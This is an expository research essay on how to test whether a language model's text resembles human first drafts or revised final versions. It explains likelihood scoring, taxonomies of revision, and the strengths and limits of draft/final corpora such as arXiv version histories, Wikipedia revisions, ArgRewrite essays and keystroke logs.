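# Testing Whether Language Model Outputs Resemble First Drafts or Final Published Versions

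## What the test asks and what each answer would look like

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. But people wrote most of the published text it learned from by drafting it, rereading it, and cutting and replacing parts before publishing. Researchers can ask whether a model's text more closely resembles first drafts or published versions, and they can test this because both versions of some texts survive.

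Preprint servers such as arXiv keep the earlier versions of a paper when its authors replace it, and Wikipedia keeps the saved revisions of its articles. A version pair consists of an earlier text, called the draft, and a later one, called the final version. Both names are slightly inaccurate. The draft is usually just the earliest version that survives, and its author may have rewritten it many times before anyone else saw it. The final version of a Wikipedia article is only the latest one. Using a set of these pairs, a researcher can check which version the model assigns a higher probability and which version the model's own writing more closely resembles. Nobody appears to have published the complete comparison for prose, so much of the evidence comes from similar designs, such as studies of computer code before and after a bug fix.

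### How a model assigns probabilities and writes

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which a model might receive as six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". In next-token prediction, the model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability.

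The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. By the formula in *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), a text of N tokens, $w_1$ to $w_N$, has the probability

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where the bar means "given": each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Take a three-token text with the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. If a different last token has probability 0.02, the product falls to 0.002, and the model finds the second text five times less probable. Real texts run to thousands of tokens and their products become unmanageably small, so researchers add up logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood, here about −4.6 for the first text and −6.2 for the second. Longer texts get lower log-likelihoods simply for being longer, which is why fair comparisons adjust for length,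 for instance by counting bits per byte.

A language model writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy sampling. More often, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. The program may also restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens, or to the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. The same model can write quite differently under different settings.

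A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its training text. Developers usually then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Chang and Bergen describe two common forms: further training on examples that people wrote to show the desired behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people would probably prefer. People may well prefer polished-looking answers, so a base model and the assistant built from it may give different results in the test.

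### What writers change when they revise

We cannot judge whether a text is "more like the final version" until we know what revision changes. Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, had twenty first-year students and twenty experienced writers each write three essays and rewrite each one twice. She sorted their changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition, reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence, theme). The scheme is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning.

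Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte built their 1981 taxonomy around that difference, and Guislain (1988) reproduces it in full in *Revision*. Text-base changes add information to a text or remove it, and surface changes do neither. Both classes have subclasses, which are shown below with invented examples.

| Kind of change | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: formal | Spelling, tense, number, punctuation, abbreviation, format | "The comittee meet in May" becomes "The committee met in May" |
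| Surface: meaning-preserving | Paraphrase | "The committee met in May" becomes "In May the committee met" |
| Text-base: microstructure | Content changes, but a summary of the text would stay the same | The author adds that the committee met in a rented hall |
| Text-base: macrostructure | Content changes enough to alter a summary | The author withdraws the claim that the committee's plan saved money |

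Faigley and Witte divided every kind of change except the formal one into six operations: addition, deletion, substitution, permutation, distribution (spreading one unit over several) and consolidation (merging several into one). The taxonomy sorts changes by their effect on meaning, regardless of accuracy. Correcting a wrong date in the middle of an article counts as a microstructure change, like adding the rented hall, so a researcher studying factual errors needs an additional label for them.

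The kinds of changes made in revision depend on the writer's experience. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, but when they revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more changes at the macrostructure level. Guislain also reports Lillian Bridwell's 1980 study of a hundred school-leavers, in which surface and word-level changes made up 57% of all revisions. A test that pools every edit in a collection like Bridwell's would mostly measure whether the model prefers tidier wording. The students' second drafts were better on the whole, but the most heavily revised papers received ratings from the top of the scale to the bottom, so a final version is not always better than a first draft.

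### Why finished training data does not settle the matter

The test may seem unnecessary at first, because models learn from published text, which has been revised, and so might be expected to write revised text.

One problem is that, alongside revised text, the training data includes forum posts, comments and chat that people typed once and never edited. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay on what next-token prediction requires of a model, mentions both casual chat and text "that people crafted over hours or days". There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of unrevised writing, which would in any case vary between training sets.

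Even if a developer trained an ordinary language model only on final versions, it would still have to write without going back. Sommers, drawing on Roland Barthes, treats this as the essential difference between speech and writing. A speaker can retract a word only by adding more words ("or rather..."), whereas a writer can cross it out and leave no trace. The model is in the speaker's position because, as Diab (2026) says in *Reviser*, it can only follow a mistake with more text. Suppose it begins a paragraph with "There are three reasons" and turns out to have only two good ones. A human author would change "three" to "two", but the model has to add a third reason or leave a paragraph that contradicts its opening. It can write a second version of the whole draft, but it produces that version in one pass too. *Can You Detect the Difference?* contrasts such models with diffusion models, which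 don't have this limit because they fill in masked positions over several rounds and can change tokens that no longer fit.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that predicting text is harder than producing it, since a good predictor has to anticipate immediately what an author took hours to work out. He adds that learning to predict human errors does not make a model equally prone to them, just as an actress can play a clumsy character without being clumsy. If he is right, the one-pass limit might do little to worsen a capable model's output. Readers of the essay objected that it establishes only what the training task is, not what the trained model becomes. One of them also pointed out that synthetic data and reinforcement learning have made the case of a model trained only to predict human text less and less relevant in practice.

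Diab's own experiment comes close to lifting the limit. Reviser is a small model that outputs a stream of editing actions (insert a token, move the cursor, delete, stop), and Diab compared it with one-pass models of the same size. When the texts were the same length, two of three automated judges preferred the one-pass model's continuations, giving Reviser a share of only 0.16 to 0.31. The third slightly preferred Reviser at the smaller of two sizes and the one-pass model at the larger. Just after repeating a token by mistake, Reviser deleted the repeat with a probability of about 0.86, but it rarely caught plausible wrong words. So the freedom to go back does not by itself yield better text. This is weak evidence about people's revisions, though, because the models have at most 300 million parameters, their training budgets differ, and Reviser learned from artificial writing orders rather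 than records of humans at work.

### The probability of a text and the probability of its history

Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, state exactly what an ordinary model leaves out. Let X be a series of versions of one document, from $x_0$ (usually a blank page) to $x_N$ (the current text). The probability of the whole series is

$$p(X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

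This formula has the same form as the earlier one, but with whole versions in place of tokens, so each version's probability depends on all the versions before it. An ordinary language model computes only $p(x_N)$, the probability of the last version alone. $p(x_N)$ is the sum of the probabilities of every series that ends in $x_N$. Since $X$ is one of those series, $p(x_N) \geq p(X)$.

As an invented example, suppose every writer produces exactly two versions of a short sentence, and the second may repeat the first. Four writers in a thousand begin with sentence A. Of these, 30% change it to sentence F, 20% keep it, and the rest change it to something else. One writer in a thousand begins with F, and 80% of them keep it. Two in a thousand begin with sentence B, which 10% of them change to F. No other writers end with A or F. The probability of ending with F is then 0.0012 + 0.0008 + 0.0002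 = 0.0022, and the probability of ending with A is 0.0008.

Among first versions, A is four times as likely as F, and among last versions, F is nearly three times as likely as A. A model whose probabilities follow first versions will therefore rank A above F, and one whose probabilities follow last versions will rank F above A. The test checks for that reversal. But the total of 0.0022 doesn't show what the writers first wrote. An ordinary model trained on the last versions would have learned the same number even if nearly all of it had come from writers who began with F and left it alone.

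Reid and Neubig then built a model of the series, called EditPro. Conditioning on every past version takes too much computation, so EditPro uses only the last few. It first predicts which tokens the next edit will keep, delete, replace or add to, and then generates the new words. They trained it on the revision histories of Wikipedia articles and of Python code, with more than two million edits of each. Access to earlier edits lowered its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the data is to a model) by up to 11.3% compared with the same model without that access, so earlier edits contain information about the next edit that the current text lacks. In the Wikipedia histories, 82.4% of the edit labels were "keep", which means that neighbouring versions are mostly the same text and differ in only a small part of it.

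### Four possible answers

The test could come out in four ways.

| Answer | Probabilities where the versions differ | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Like final versions | The final wording scores higher for every kind of edit | Errors, structure and claims occur at the rates found in final versions |
| Like drafts | The draft's wording scores higher wherever many writers make the same first choice | Loose order, repetition and unqualified claims, at the rates found in drafts |
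| A mixture by feature | The final wording scores higher for some kinds of edit, the draft's for others | For instance, finished grammar with first-draft errors of fact |
| Unlike either | No steady preference, or low scores for both versions | Features that lie outside the range of both drafts and final versions |

The condition in the second row matters because most people spell "committee" correctly even in a first draft. A model trained only on drafts would therefore still give the correct spelling a higher probability than "comittee", and would favor the final version wherever an author had fixed that slip. The first two answers thus both predict that the final version will win on spelling. Edits are informative when the first attempt is a common one, such as a standard opening sentence that authors tend to cut later. For rare slips, how often they appear in the model's own writing is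 better evidence.

Existing findings on grammar fit the first and third answers equally well. Chang and Bergen report that models consistently give grammatical tokens higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones in tests that change a single word ("the boy eats" against "the boy eat"). *Who Wrote This?* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, found that a corrector typically makes fewer additions and deletions in model output than in human writing. Neither paper compared drafts with final versions, and both concern older models.

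The third answer also requires the model's remaining faults to be ones found in drafts, and inaccuracy alone doesn't show this. A scientist's first draft may overstate the result of an experiment that was actually run. If a model invents the experiment, the error belongs to neither a draft nor a published version, so it counts towards the fourth answer. A style shared by different models would also count towards the fourth answer. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found such a style when three models rewrote personal narratives and all shifted the style in the same direction.

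### What a model expects, what it writes, and what stays hidden

A model "expects" a text if it gives the text a high probability. Comparing a model's scores for a draft and its final version can give a different result from examining what the model writes, even if the program draws tokens strictly according to the probabilities and so produces each text exactly as often as the model expects it. Scoring compares two particular texts, both extremely improbable, so a model can rate the final version a thousand times more probable than the draft and still write something else nearly every time. During scoring, the model also has a human author's words as context at each point, whereas during writing it has its own, so an awkward early choice affects everything after it. In addition, most programs do not draw strictly according to the probabilities. Cautious settings discard improbable tokens,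 which removes many slips along with some of the better words, so the same model's writing can look more finished at one setting than at another.

Neither measurement shows whether the model revised anything internally before producing a word. Researchers studying human writing met the same problem long ago, since a clean first draft can follow a lot of rethinking or none. Jill Fitzgerald's definition of revision, which Haar quotes at length in *Definitions and Distinctions*, includes changes a writer makes mentally before any text exists. Witte called this pre-textual revision, and Guislain uses the idea to explain why a paper with hardly any visible changes can earn a high rating.

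The same goes for a model that writes "There are two reasons" and then gives two. It may have worked out the whole paragraph internally in advance, or it may have completed a familiar phrase that happened to fit. The words are identical in both cases, and the probabilities can be too. Telling the cases apart requires examining the inside of the network, which Chang and Bergen treat as a separate line of research from studies of output and probabilities. Reviser records its deletions, but only once it has written something.

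## Choosing a collection of drafts and final versions

A draft and its final version show only part of a text's revision history. If the draft is a paper that its authors had already polished for submission, the comparison can show whether a model's writing is more like the text before or after the last corrections, but not whether it resembles a first draft. Before choosing a collection of these pairs, a researcher therefore needs to know how finished the drafts were, who revised them and why, and how much changed.

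Most large corpora cover the end of the writing process, because people publish late versions and delete early ones. The corpora with rougher drafts are small, and in some of them the drafts are artificial.

### First and last versions on arXiv

arXiv is a free archive where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Tan and Lee (2014), in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, took the roughly 70,000 papers that authors submitted in 2011 and found that 27,700 had more than one version. They set aside papers with no usable source file and papers whose text had not changed, which left 23,000 whose first and last versions differ.

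A program matched the sections of each paper by title, and then the sentences by the sequences of words they shared. Tan and Lee sorted the changed sentences into three types: deletions, which have no counterpart in the last version; typo fixes, in which every difference amounts to fewer than three character edits; and rewrites, which are all the rest. Most of the changes were rewrites, and deletions were also common, especially in the middle sections of papers. Typo fixes made up a smaller share than one might expect, which helps the test because they are weak evidence of which stage a model reproduces.

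The scheme has no type for sentences that authors added. Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) counted these too when they built the arXivEdits corpus. They picked 1,000 papers at random from the 600,000 on arXiv with more than one version and obtained readable text for 1,790 versions of 751 of them. Crowdworkers judged which sentences corresponded between one version and the next. Authors had copied 95,110 sentences unchanged, reworded 17,755, deleted 17,315 and added 25,229. Additions were the most common change, at about 42% of all changes. An added sentence has no earlier wording to compare it with, so a test that compares two wordings of the same passage misses much of what authors do when they revise.

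Two trained annotators also labelled the purpose of 2,122 edits within reworded sentences. They labelled 28.8% as changes to scientific content, 28.6% as better wording, 25.4% as grammar and typo fixes, and 17.2% as formatting. The share for grammar and typos seems high compared with Tan and Lee's result because the two studies counted different things. Tan and Lee counted a sentence as a typo fix only if all its changes were tiny, while Jiang and colleagues counted every edit separately. Their count therefore includes small corrections, such as to a verb ending, that authors often make while rewriting a sentence.

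In papers with exactly two versions, a median of 19.0% of sentences changed. Authors rewrote about 3.7% of papers almost completely. Changes within a sentence are usually small as well. *Neural semi-Markov CRF for Monolingual Word Alignment* (Lan, Jiang and Xu, 2021) matched the words in 200 reworded sentence pairs from arXiv. About 88% of the words had a match in the other version, and 93% of the matches were between identical words, so roughly five words changed in a sentence of 29.

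How much authors revise depends on their field and the number of authors. Tan and Lee found the most changes in mathematics, which they link to mathematicians' custom of using arXiv to share results early. Papers in statistics and the quantitative fields changed most relative to their length. Single-author papers changed more than papers with several authors, perhaps because groups post a more polished first version, or because a lone author can revise more freely. A researcher who wants arXiv drafts from the earliest possible stage might start with single-author mathematics papers, although these contain so many formulas that they would leave less prose to compare.

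Tan and Lee, who were mainly interested in the strength of claims, asked nine non-specialists to compare the sentences in each of 500 pairs from abstracts and introductions. In 386 pairs, at least five of the nine agreed. They judged the last version stronger in 194 of these, weaker in 93, and equally strong in 99. The judges were not very reliable, because they tended to treat any added detail as evidence. For example, most of them called one sentence stronger after "experiments" was narrowed to "one experimental data set". Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that authors overstate their findings at first and add qualifications later. Bold claims in a model's output should count as a sign of draft-like writing only if the drafts in the corpus prove to be bolder than the final versions.

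### From preprint to journal article

The last arXiv version of a paper is not always the same as the published one, since journals edit papers too. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (Klein, Farb and colleagues, 2016) examines how much that editing changes. The study matched arXiv papers to journal articles through the permanent identifiers that authors had entered, and obtained 12,202 published versions, 96% of them from Elsevier. Of the matched papers, 58% had more than one arXiv version, compared with about 35% of the 1.1 million papers then on arXiv, so results from one group may not carry over to the other.

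Klein and colleagues concluded that the text of papers changes very little between preprint and publication. They compared preprints with their journal articles on five measures of similarity that run from 0 to 1. One of these, cosine similarity, measures whether the same words occur in similar proportions. When they compared the main text of the latest preprint with the journal article, 80% of pairs scored above 0.9 on this measure. When they used the first preprint instead, the number of pairs above 0.9 fell by only about 2%.

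This conclusion is too strong for the purposes of the test. Cosine similarity ignores word order, so two versions of a paper would score high even if the author had rewritten every sentence with the same technical vocabulary. Two of the other measures compare only which characters occur in each text, and those hardly vary between papers in English. A more useful measure is edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Only 34% of the latest preprints scored above 0.9 on this measure. For first preprints, the number above 0.9 was 43% lower, or about 19% of pairs. Even a score of 0.9 allows a good deal of editing, because the score is one minus the edit distance divided by the combined length of the two texts. Two articles of 50,000 characters each can therefore differ by 10,000 character edits and still reach 0.9.

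Some of those differences come from converting files rather than editing. One format may have long dashes where another has hyphens. A researcher who pairs a preprint with a journal article has to remove such differences first, or the model's scores will partly depend on the type of dash. The researcher also has to check the dates, because in about 5% of the matched papers the first arXiv version appeared after the journal article, so the supposed draft was the later text.

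### Papers before and after peer review

On arXiv, we usually don't know why an author changed a passage. The reasons are easier to find for papers that went through open peer review, where reviewers publish comments on a submitted paper and its authors then revise it. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) presents Re3-Sci, a corpus of 314 pairs of submitted and revised papers from language processing, science policy, public health and computational biology. Three annotators labelled each of the 11,648 sentence edits with what the author did and for what purpose.

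On average, 18.45 sentences were edited for every 100 in the submitted paper. This is close to the figure for arXivEdits, although that figure is a median and the two studies define the ratio slightly differently. Edits that changed a fact, a piece of evidence or a claim averaged 11.18 per 100 sentences, about three fifths of the total. The most heavily edited papers were often not the ones whose content changed most. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the main problem in these heavily edited papers was usually the language.

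Authors corrected grammar and clarity more often near the beginning of a paper and changed content more often near the end, and the edits were concentrated in a few paragraphs. A sample of only abstracts and introductions would therefore contain more polishing and fewer changes to content than revision as a whole. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) offers another labelled corpus, but its texts average only 197 words, compared with 5,033 in Re3-Sci, so it suits questions about wording better than questions about structure.

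Reviewers' requests make it harder to interpret the differences between drafts and final versions. If a reviewer asks for a second experiment and the authors add three paragraphs about it, the paper becomes more convincing, but the authors would not have written those paragraphs by rereading and revising their own prose. Ruan and colleagues linked reviewers' requests to the resulting edits in 42 of the papers, and *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) links comments to edits in computer science papers, so a researcher could analyse the requested changes separately.

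### A first arXiv version is not a first draft

All of the corpora so far begin with a text that its authors thought was ready for other people to read. For example, Jiang and colleagues posted two versions of their arXivEdits paper on arXiv five days apart, and the record there lists it as accepted at EMNLP 2022, a conference on language processing. A corpus that included this pair would treat an almost finished conference paper as a draft. Other preprints are less finished, but in *CASIMIR*, Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2024) also describe papers on arXiv as closer to their final form than papers on the reviewing site OpenReview.

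*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) logged the keystrokes of ten computer science graduate students working on five papers that were later posted to arXiv. Over the five projects, the students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000, or 53 for every 100 added. The ratio ranged from 30 to 68 per 100. Some of the deleted words must have come back in another place or form, so the figure overstates how much the students discarded. Still, they did a lot of rewriting that arXiv's version history doesn't record.

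This limits what we can conclude if the model shows no measurable preference for either version of the arXiv papers. The model may be insensitive to revision, or the two versions may be too alike for the test to separate them. Such a result isn't evidence against the idea that models write like people producing rough drafts, because the comparison included no rough drafts.

A clear preference for the earlier version is also easy to misread. On an invented scale, the author's first notes might score 0, the first arXiv version 90 and the journal article 100. A model scoring 40 and a model scoring 89 are both nearer to the arXiv version than to the article, so both would be classed as "more like the draft", although the first writes rough text and the second writes text that is nearly ready to publish. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a corpus that includes drafts rougher than the arXiv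 version.

### Wikipedia and other texts that keep changing

Wikipedia's saved revisions include the first few sentences that someone typed to create each page. They therefore contain an enormous number of what look like rough drafts, which arXiv lacks, but an article's history doesn't show one writer's progress towards a finished text.

The latest revision is not really final, since the next editor may undo it an hour later. Most articles also have many authors. Someone who rewrites a stranger's paragraph is acting as an editor, and may change things the first writer would have left alone or add a clumsy sentence to a good passage.

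Many edits have nothing to do with the quality of the writing. When a town elects a new mayor, somebody replaces the old name. A model whose training data ends before the election will give the old sentence a higher probability, and a careless test would count this as a preference for drafts. Vandalism biases the result the other way. If a visitor replaces a paragraph with insults and an editor restores it, the vandalised page looks like a draft and the restored page like its revision, and almost any model will give the restored page a higher probability.

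House style is a subtler problem. Wikipedia's guidelines call for neutral wording and set conventions for dates, headings and citations, so later versions move towards an encyclopedic style. Tan and Lee observed that no earlier scheme for classifying Wikipedia edits had a category for the strength of claims, and related this to the site's aim of neutrality. A model that prefers the later wording may only have learned Wikipedia's style.

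Existing datasets reduce these problems but don't remove them. Reid and Neubig built their collection of 2.5 million edits from a complete copy of the English Wikipedia. They stripped the formatting code, dropped revisions that changed only hidden information, and split articles of more than 2,000 tokens into their subsections. The resulting texts average 333 words. They also kept editors' short summaries of their changes, so a researcher could, for example, select edits whose summary mentions copy-editing. Only 0.1% of the labels are insertions, but this doesn't mean that editors rarely add text, because each insertion is marked only on the single token before it, however long the inserted text is.

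Reid and Neubig collected edits between consecutive revisions because they wanted to model how a document develops step by step. Consecutive revisions usually differ only slightly, and so do the sentence pairs that other researchers have taken from Wikipedia's histories. Lan and colleagues matched about 92% of the words in 4,099 revised sentence pairs from Wikipedia, and 94% of the matches were identical. A test of writing stages would do better to pair an early version of an article with a much later one. Choosing versions that stood unchanged for several weeks would filter out most vandalism, since editors usually remove it quickly. However, the early and late versions may differ so much that few passages still correspond.

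Wikipedia's volunteers also grade articles, from "stub" for the most rudimentary to "featured article" for the best. Low and high grades are a poor substitute for drafts and final versions when they come from different articles. A stub about a village and a featured article about a war differ in subject, length and number of sources, and any of these could explain why a model scores one higher. A stub can also be short but flawlessly written. The grades are more useful within a single article, where a researcher can compare the text before and after editors prepared it for promotion, although part of the difference will still be new material and better sourcing.

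wikiHow, a site of practical instructions that readers can edit, avoids one of these difficulties. The way to fold a shirt doesn't change with the news, so a larger share of the edits should be attempts to explain the same thing more clearly. The site has many authors and no final versions either, however, and its guides consist of short commands, which makes them a poor basis for conclusions about essays or papers.

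News reports change with events even more than encyclopedia articles do, but unlike Wikipedia articles, they are written by professionals. An outlet may publish its first report within minutes of an event, so that version can be closer to a real first draft than a preprint is. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on why people edit, cites *NewsEdits*, a dataset of successive versions of news articles. Ruan and colleagues point out that the work on news revisions matched the versions to each other but paid little attention to the reasons for the edits. Someone would therefore have to separate the edits that improved the writing from those that updated the facts. If that worked, news reports could show whether a model's prose is closer to a professional's hurried first attempt or to the same report after editing.

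### Essays with early drafts

*ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), a corpus of essays, is the best source of complete early drafts in which one person wrote and revised the whole text. The researchers recruited 86 writers at two universities in Pittsburgh: 58% were undergraduates, 28% were graduate students, and the rest were mostly researchers and lecturers. Four fifths were native speakers of English. Everyone read the same article about self-driving cars and then wrote an opinion piece for or against them, as if for a local newspaper.

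The writers had about an hour for each of three drafts. They wrote the first at home. A few days later, each received an expert's comments on the essay's strengths and weaknesses and revised it. For the third draft they came to a laboratory, where most of them saw their earlier changes marked on a screen, sometimes with labels stating the purpose of each change. The average length rose from 516 words to 568 and then 665.

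Of the 3,238 sentence changes that the annotators labelled by purpose, 58% affected content, such as a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning behind it (61% in the first round of revision and 56% in the second). Writers deleted 324 sentences in their first revision and 174 in their second, which fits the idea that the early drafts were still unsettled. Only 77 changes concerned the order of the material, so the corpus is of little use for testing whether a model's loose structure resembles that of a draft.

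Two features make the corpus especially suitable. Experts scored every draft, so a researcher can leave out pairs in which the later draft is no better than the earlier one. All the writers also had the same instructions and reading, so a researcher can give both to a model and compare its essay with 86 human attempts at the same task.

The corpus is limited because its essays share a single topic and none were published. The third draft is final only in the sense that the study ended there, and a newspaper editor might have asked for more changes. The comments also influenced the revisions, as reviewers' comments do with papers. The first draft is not the writer's first attempt at every sentence, because an hour is long enough to go back and change things, but it is much closer to a first attempt than a paper on arXiv is.

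### "Drafts" made from finished texts

Because authors rarely keep rough sentences, some researchers have made their own. In *Diamonds in the Rough*, Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019) wanted to train programs to turn an inexperienced writer's rough English into academic prose, a task they call SentRev. They took sentences of 70 to 120 characters from papers accepted at a leading conference on language processing and translated them into Japanese by machine. Two of the researchers, both native speakers, threw out the bad translations. Japanese crowdworkers then had 15 minutes to translate three sentences back into English, and could insert a marker wherever they didn't know the right expression. After discarding careless work, Ito and colleagues had 10,804 pairs of rough and published sentences.

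The "drafts" are certainly rough. A third of them contain at least one marked gap. On average, a draft differs from the published sentence by about 47 character edits, compared with 12 or fewer in three other corpora that Ito and colleagues looked at. Three annotators compared the two versions in a sample of pairs and found the draft less fluent 94.8% of the time.

But each draft was derived from the published sentence, so these pairs are not a record of anyone revising. They contrast an expert's English with that of people who mostly had never written a paper and were translating under time pressure. If a model prefers the published sentences, that shows only that it favours fluent academic English, which nobody doubts. Even the very simple model used by Ito and colleagues, which predicts each word from the previous four and was trained on other papers in the same field, had a perplexity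 of 1,373 on the drafts and 147 on the published sentences. The pairs are still useful for checking a scoring method, because a method that finds no difference between them probably contains a mistake.

A later paper, *Langsmith* (Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), tested a writing assistant of the same name on "first drafts" that were machine translations of the Japanese abstracts of eight journal papers. Sixteen students each revised two of these drafts, one with the assistant and one without. Professional translators produced the "final drafts" separately from the Japanese, so the final drafts are not revisions of the first drafts.

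The revisions that students made without the assistant do form real pairs with the machine translations they corrected. On an automatic measure of closeness to the professional translation, where higher is better, the machine translations scored −0.70 and the students' revisions −0.51. Such pairs might help us study what people find wrong with machine-written text, but they don't show what human first drafts look like.

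### Keystroke records

Of the sources here, only keystroke logs contain words that a writer typed and then deleted before anyone else could see them. The ScholaWrite data from Le and colleagues contain 61,504 writing actions from November 2023 to February 2024, each with the text before and after it and a label for the writer's purpose. In one entry, the writer corrects "expct" to "aspect". A researcher can use such a log to reconstruct the recorded text as it stood at any moment.

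It is hard to decide which version to call the draft, because writers revise while they are still producing new text. Le and colleagues classed 57% of the actions as producing new text, about a quarter as revision and about a tenth as planning, and writers alternated among these activities throughout. More than half of the writing sessions involved at least three different purposes. A researcher could use the first complete version of each sentence, or the whole document as it stood on the first day when every section had some text. Under the second definition, the draft would include many sentences that the author had already reworked, which could change the test's result.

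The log also doesn't cover everyone's contributions. In four of the five projects, only one of the three or four authors took part, and in the fifth, nine of eighteen did. A researcher would have to remove formatting commands and private notes from the text. The students were also writing a year after the release of ChatGPT, so some of the sentences they entered may have come from a language model. The label for new text explicitly covers sentences borrowed from elsewhere.

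The newer *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tracks human editors character by character as they improve abstracts written by people or by AI systems. Most of the improvement came from replacing and cutting words, and the human and AI abstracts still differed statistically after editing. Every abstract was complete before editing began, so these records show in fine detail how a text is polished, but not how it is first drafted.

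### Matching the corpus to the claim

No single corpus covers many texts from the first typed sentence to publication. The most practical choice is probably to combine ArgRewrite V.2, for its early drafts, with arXivEdits or Re3-Sci, whose labels separate wording changes from content changes. If a model's outputs resembled the later versions of the papers but the earlier versions of the essays, its writing might fall between a first draft and a published version, although differences in genre and writers' skill could produce the same pattern.

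| Corpus | What the draft is | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Lee's 23,000 arXiv papers | A paper that its authors thought fit to post | A model prefers the earlier or later wording of nearly finished papers, in some fields more than others | A model's writing does or does not resemble rough drafts |
| Klein and colleagues' 12,202 matched papers | A preprint of a journal article | A model prefers the preprint's text or the journal's | The same holds for papers that never reach a journal |
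| arXivEdits, by Jiang and colleagues (751 papers) | A paper that its authors thought fit to post | A model's preference depends on the purpose of a late edit, such as grammar, style or content | A model's writing does or does not resemble rough drafts |
| Re3-Sci, by Ruan and colleagues (314 pairs) | A paper as submitted to reviewers | A model's text is more like papers before or after peer review, in language or in content | Authors would have made the same changes without reviewers |
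| Reid and Neubig's 2.5 million Wikipedia edits | The revision just before an edit | A model prefers the wording before or after an edit, where the facts stayed the same | A model resembles one author's early or late work |
| News reports in several versions | The first report that an outlet published | A model's prose is closer to quick professional copy or to the edited report, where the facts stayed the same | A model prefers drafts, if the later version contains new facts |
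| ArgRewrite V.2, by Kashefi and colleagues (86 writers) | An essay after about an hour's work | A model's essay is more like a first or a revised attempt at the same task | A model's essay is like published professional writing |
| SentRev pairs, by Ito and colleagues (10,804 sentences) | A crowdworker's back-translation of a published sentence | A scoring method can detect a large difference in fluency | A model prefers what authors arrive at by revising |
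| Langsmith abstracts, by Ito and colleagues (8 texts) | A machine translation | People change certain things when they correct machine text | Human first drafts have certain features |
| ScholaWrite, by Le and colleagues (5 papers) | The recorded text at any moment the researcher chooses | In these papers, a model's scores favour sentences as the writers first typed them or as they left them | The same holds for other writers and fields |

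## Matching passages and selecting the edits that count

A corpus supplies whole documents in two versions, but the test needs short passages that differ in a known way. It takes several steps to get from one to the other, and *Making Revisions Understandable* warns that mistakes in the early steps carry over into the labels at the end. This invented pair of sentences will go through all of them:

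> Draft: "We tested the method on long documents, and it works much better then the baseline, see Figure 3."
>
> Final version: "We tested the method on 40 long documents, and it is clearly better than the baseline (Fig. 3)."

Jourdan and colleagues automated the whole preparation to build CASIMIR, a corpus of 15,646 papers from OpenReview. They checked two of the steps by hand, so we know roughly how often those steps produce errors.

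### Extracting the text

Papers are easiest to convert when their LaTeX source is available, because LaTeX marks up ordinary text with commands that a program can strip out. Even then, Jiang and colleagues had to extend an existing program to handle authors' custom commands and text stored in separate files. They kept only papers that still made sense without their equations.

OpenReview offers papers only as PDFs, which record where each character sits on the page but often not which paragraph it belongs to. Jourdan and colleagues first tried the extraction program GROBID, but it dropped parts of sentences and mistook some paragraphs for figures, moving them to the end of the document. If this happened in only one version of a paper, the moved paragraph would look like a revision. They switched to VILA, which kept all the text in order but still misplaced some section boundaries and garbled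 formulas inside paragraphs. Then they removed the bibliography, page numbers and line numbers, and replaced equations, figures and tables with fixed tags.

Many conferences print line numbers in submitted papers but not in published ones. If a line number were left in the example, the draft would read "long docu- 217 ments". Almost any model would assign that text a low probability, so the final version would score higher because of the page layout.

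A researcher using Wikipedia has to remove the site's markup. For *TiC-LM*, a benchmark for keeping language models up to date, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used WikiExtractor, which keeps only an article's main text.

### Matching paragraphs and sentences

Papers repeat points, so a sentence in the draft's introduction may resemble one in the final version's conclusion. Matching larger units such as paragraphs first prevents many false matches and saves work, but it misses sentences the author moved elsewhere. In a pilot study of 18 pairs of versions, Jiang and colleagues found that their paragraph matching covered 92.1% of the reworded sentence pairs.

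D'Arcy and colleagues published a simple formula for matching paragraphs, which they used to build ARIES, their corpus of papers revised after review. For draft paragraph $s_i$ and final paragraph $t_j$, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \text{bigram}(s_i, t_j) - \frac{|m(j-1)+1-i|}{|S|}$$

The first term measures how many two-word sequences the paragraphs share. In the second, $m(j-1)$ is the position of the draft paragraph that matched the previous final paragraph, and $|S|$ is the number of paragraphs in the draft. The second term lowers the score of draft paragraphs far from the expected position. The program takes the best match if it scores above 10%, and otherwise treats the final paragraph as new. Draft paragraphs without a match count as deleted.

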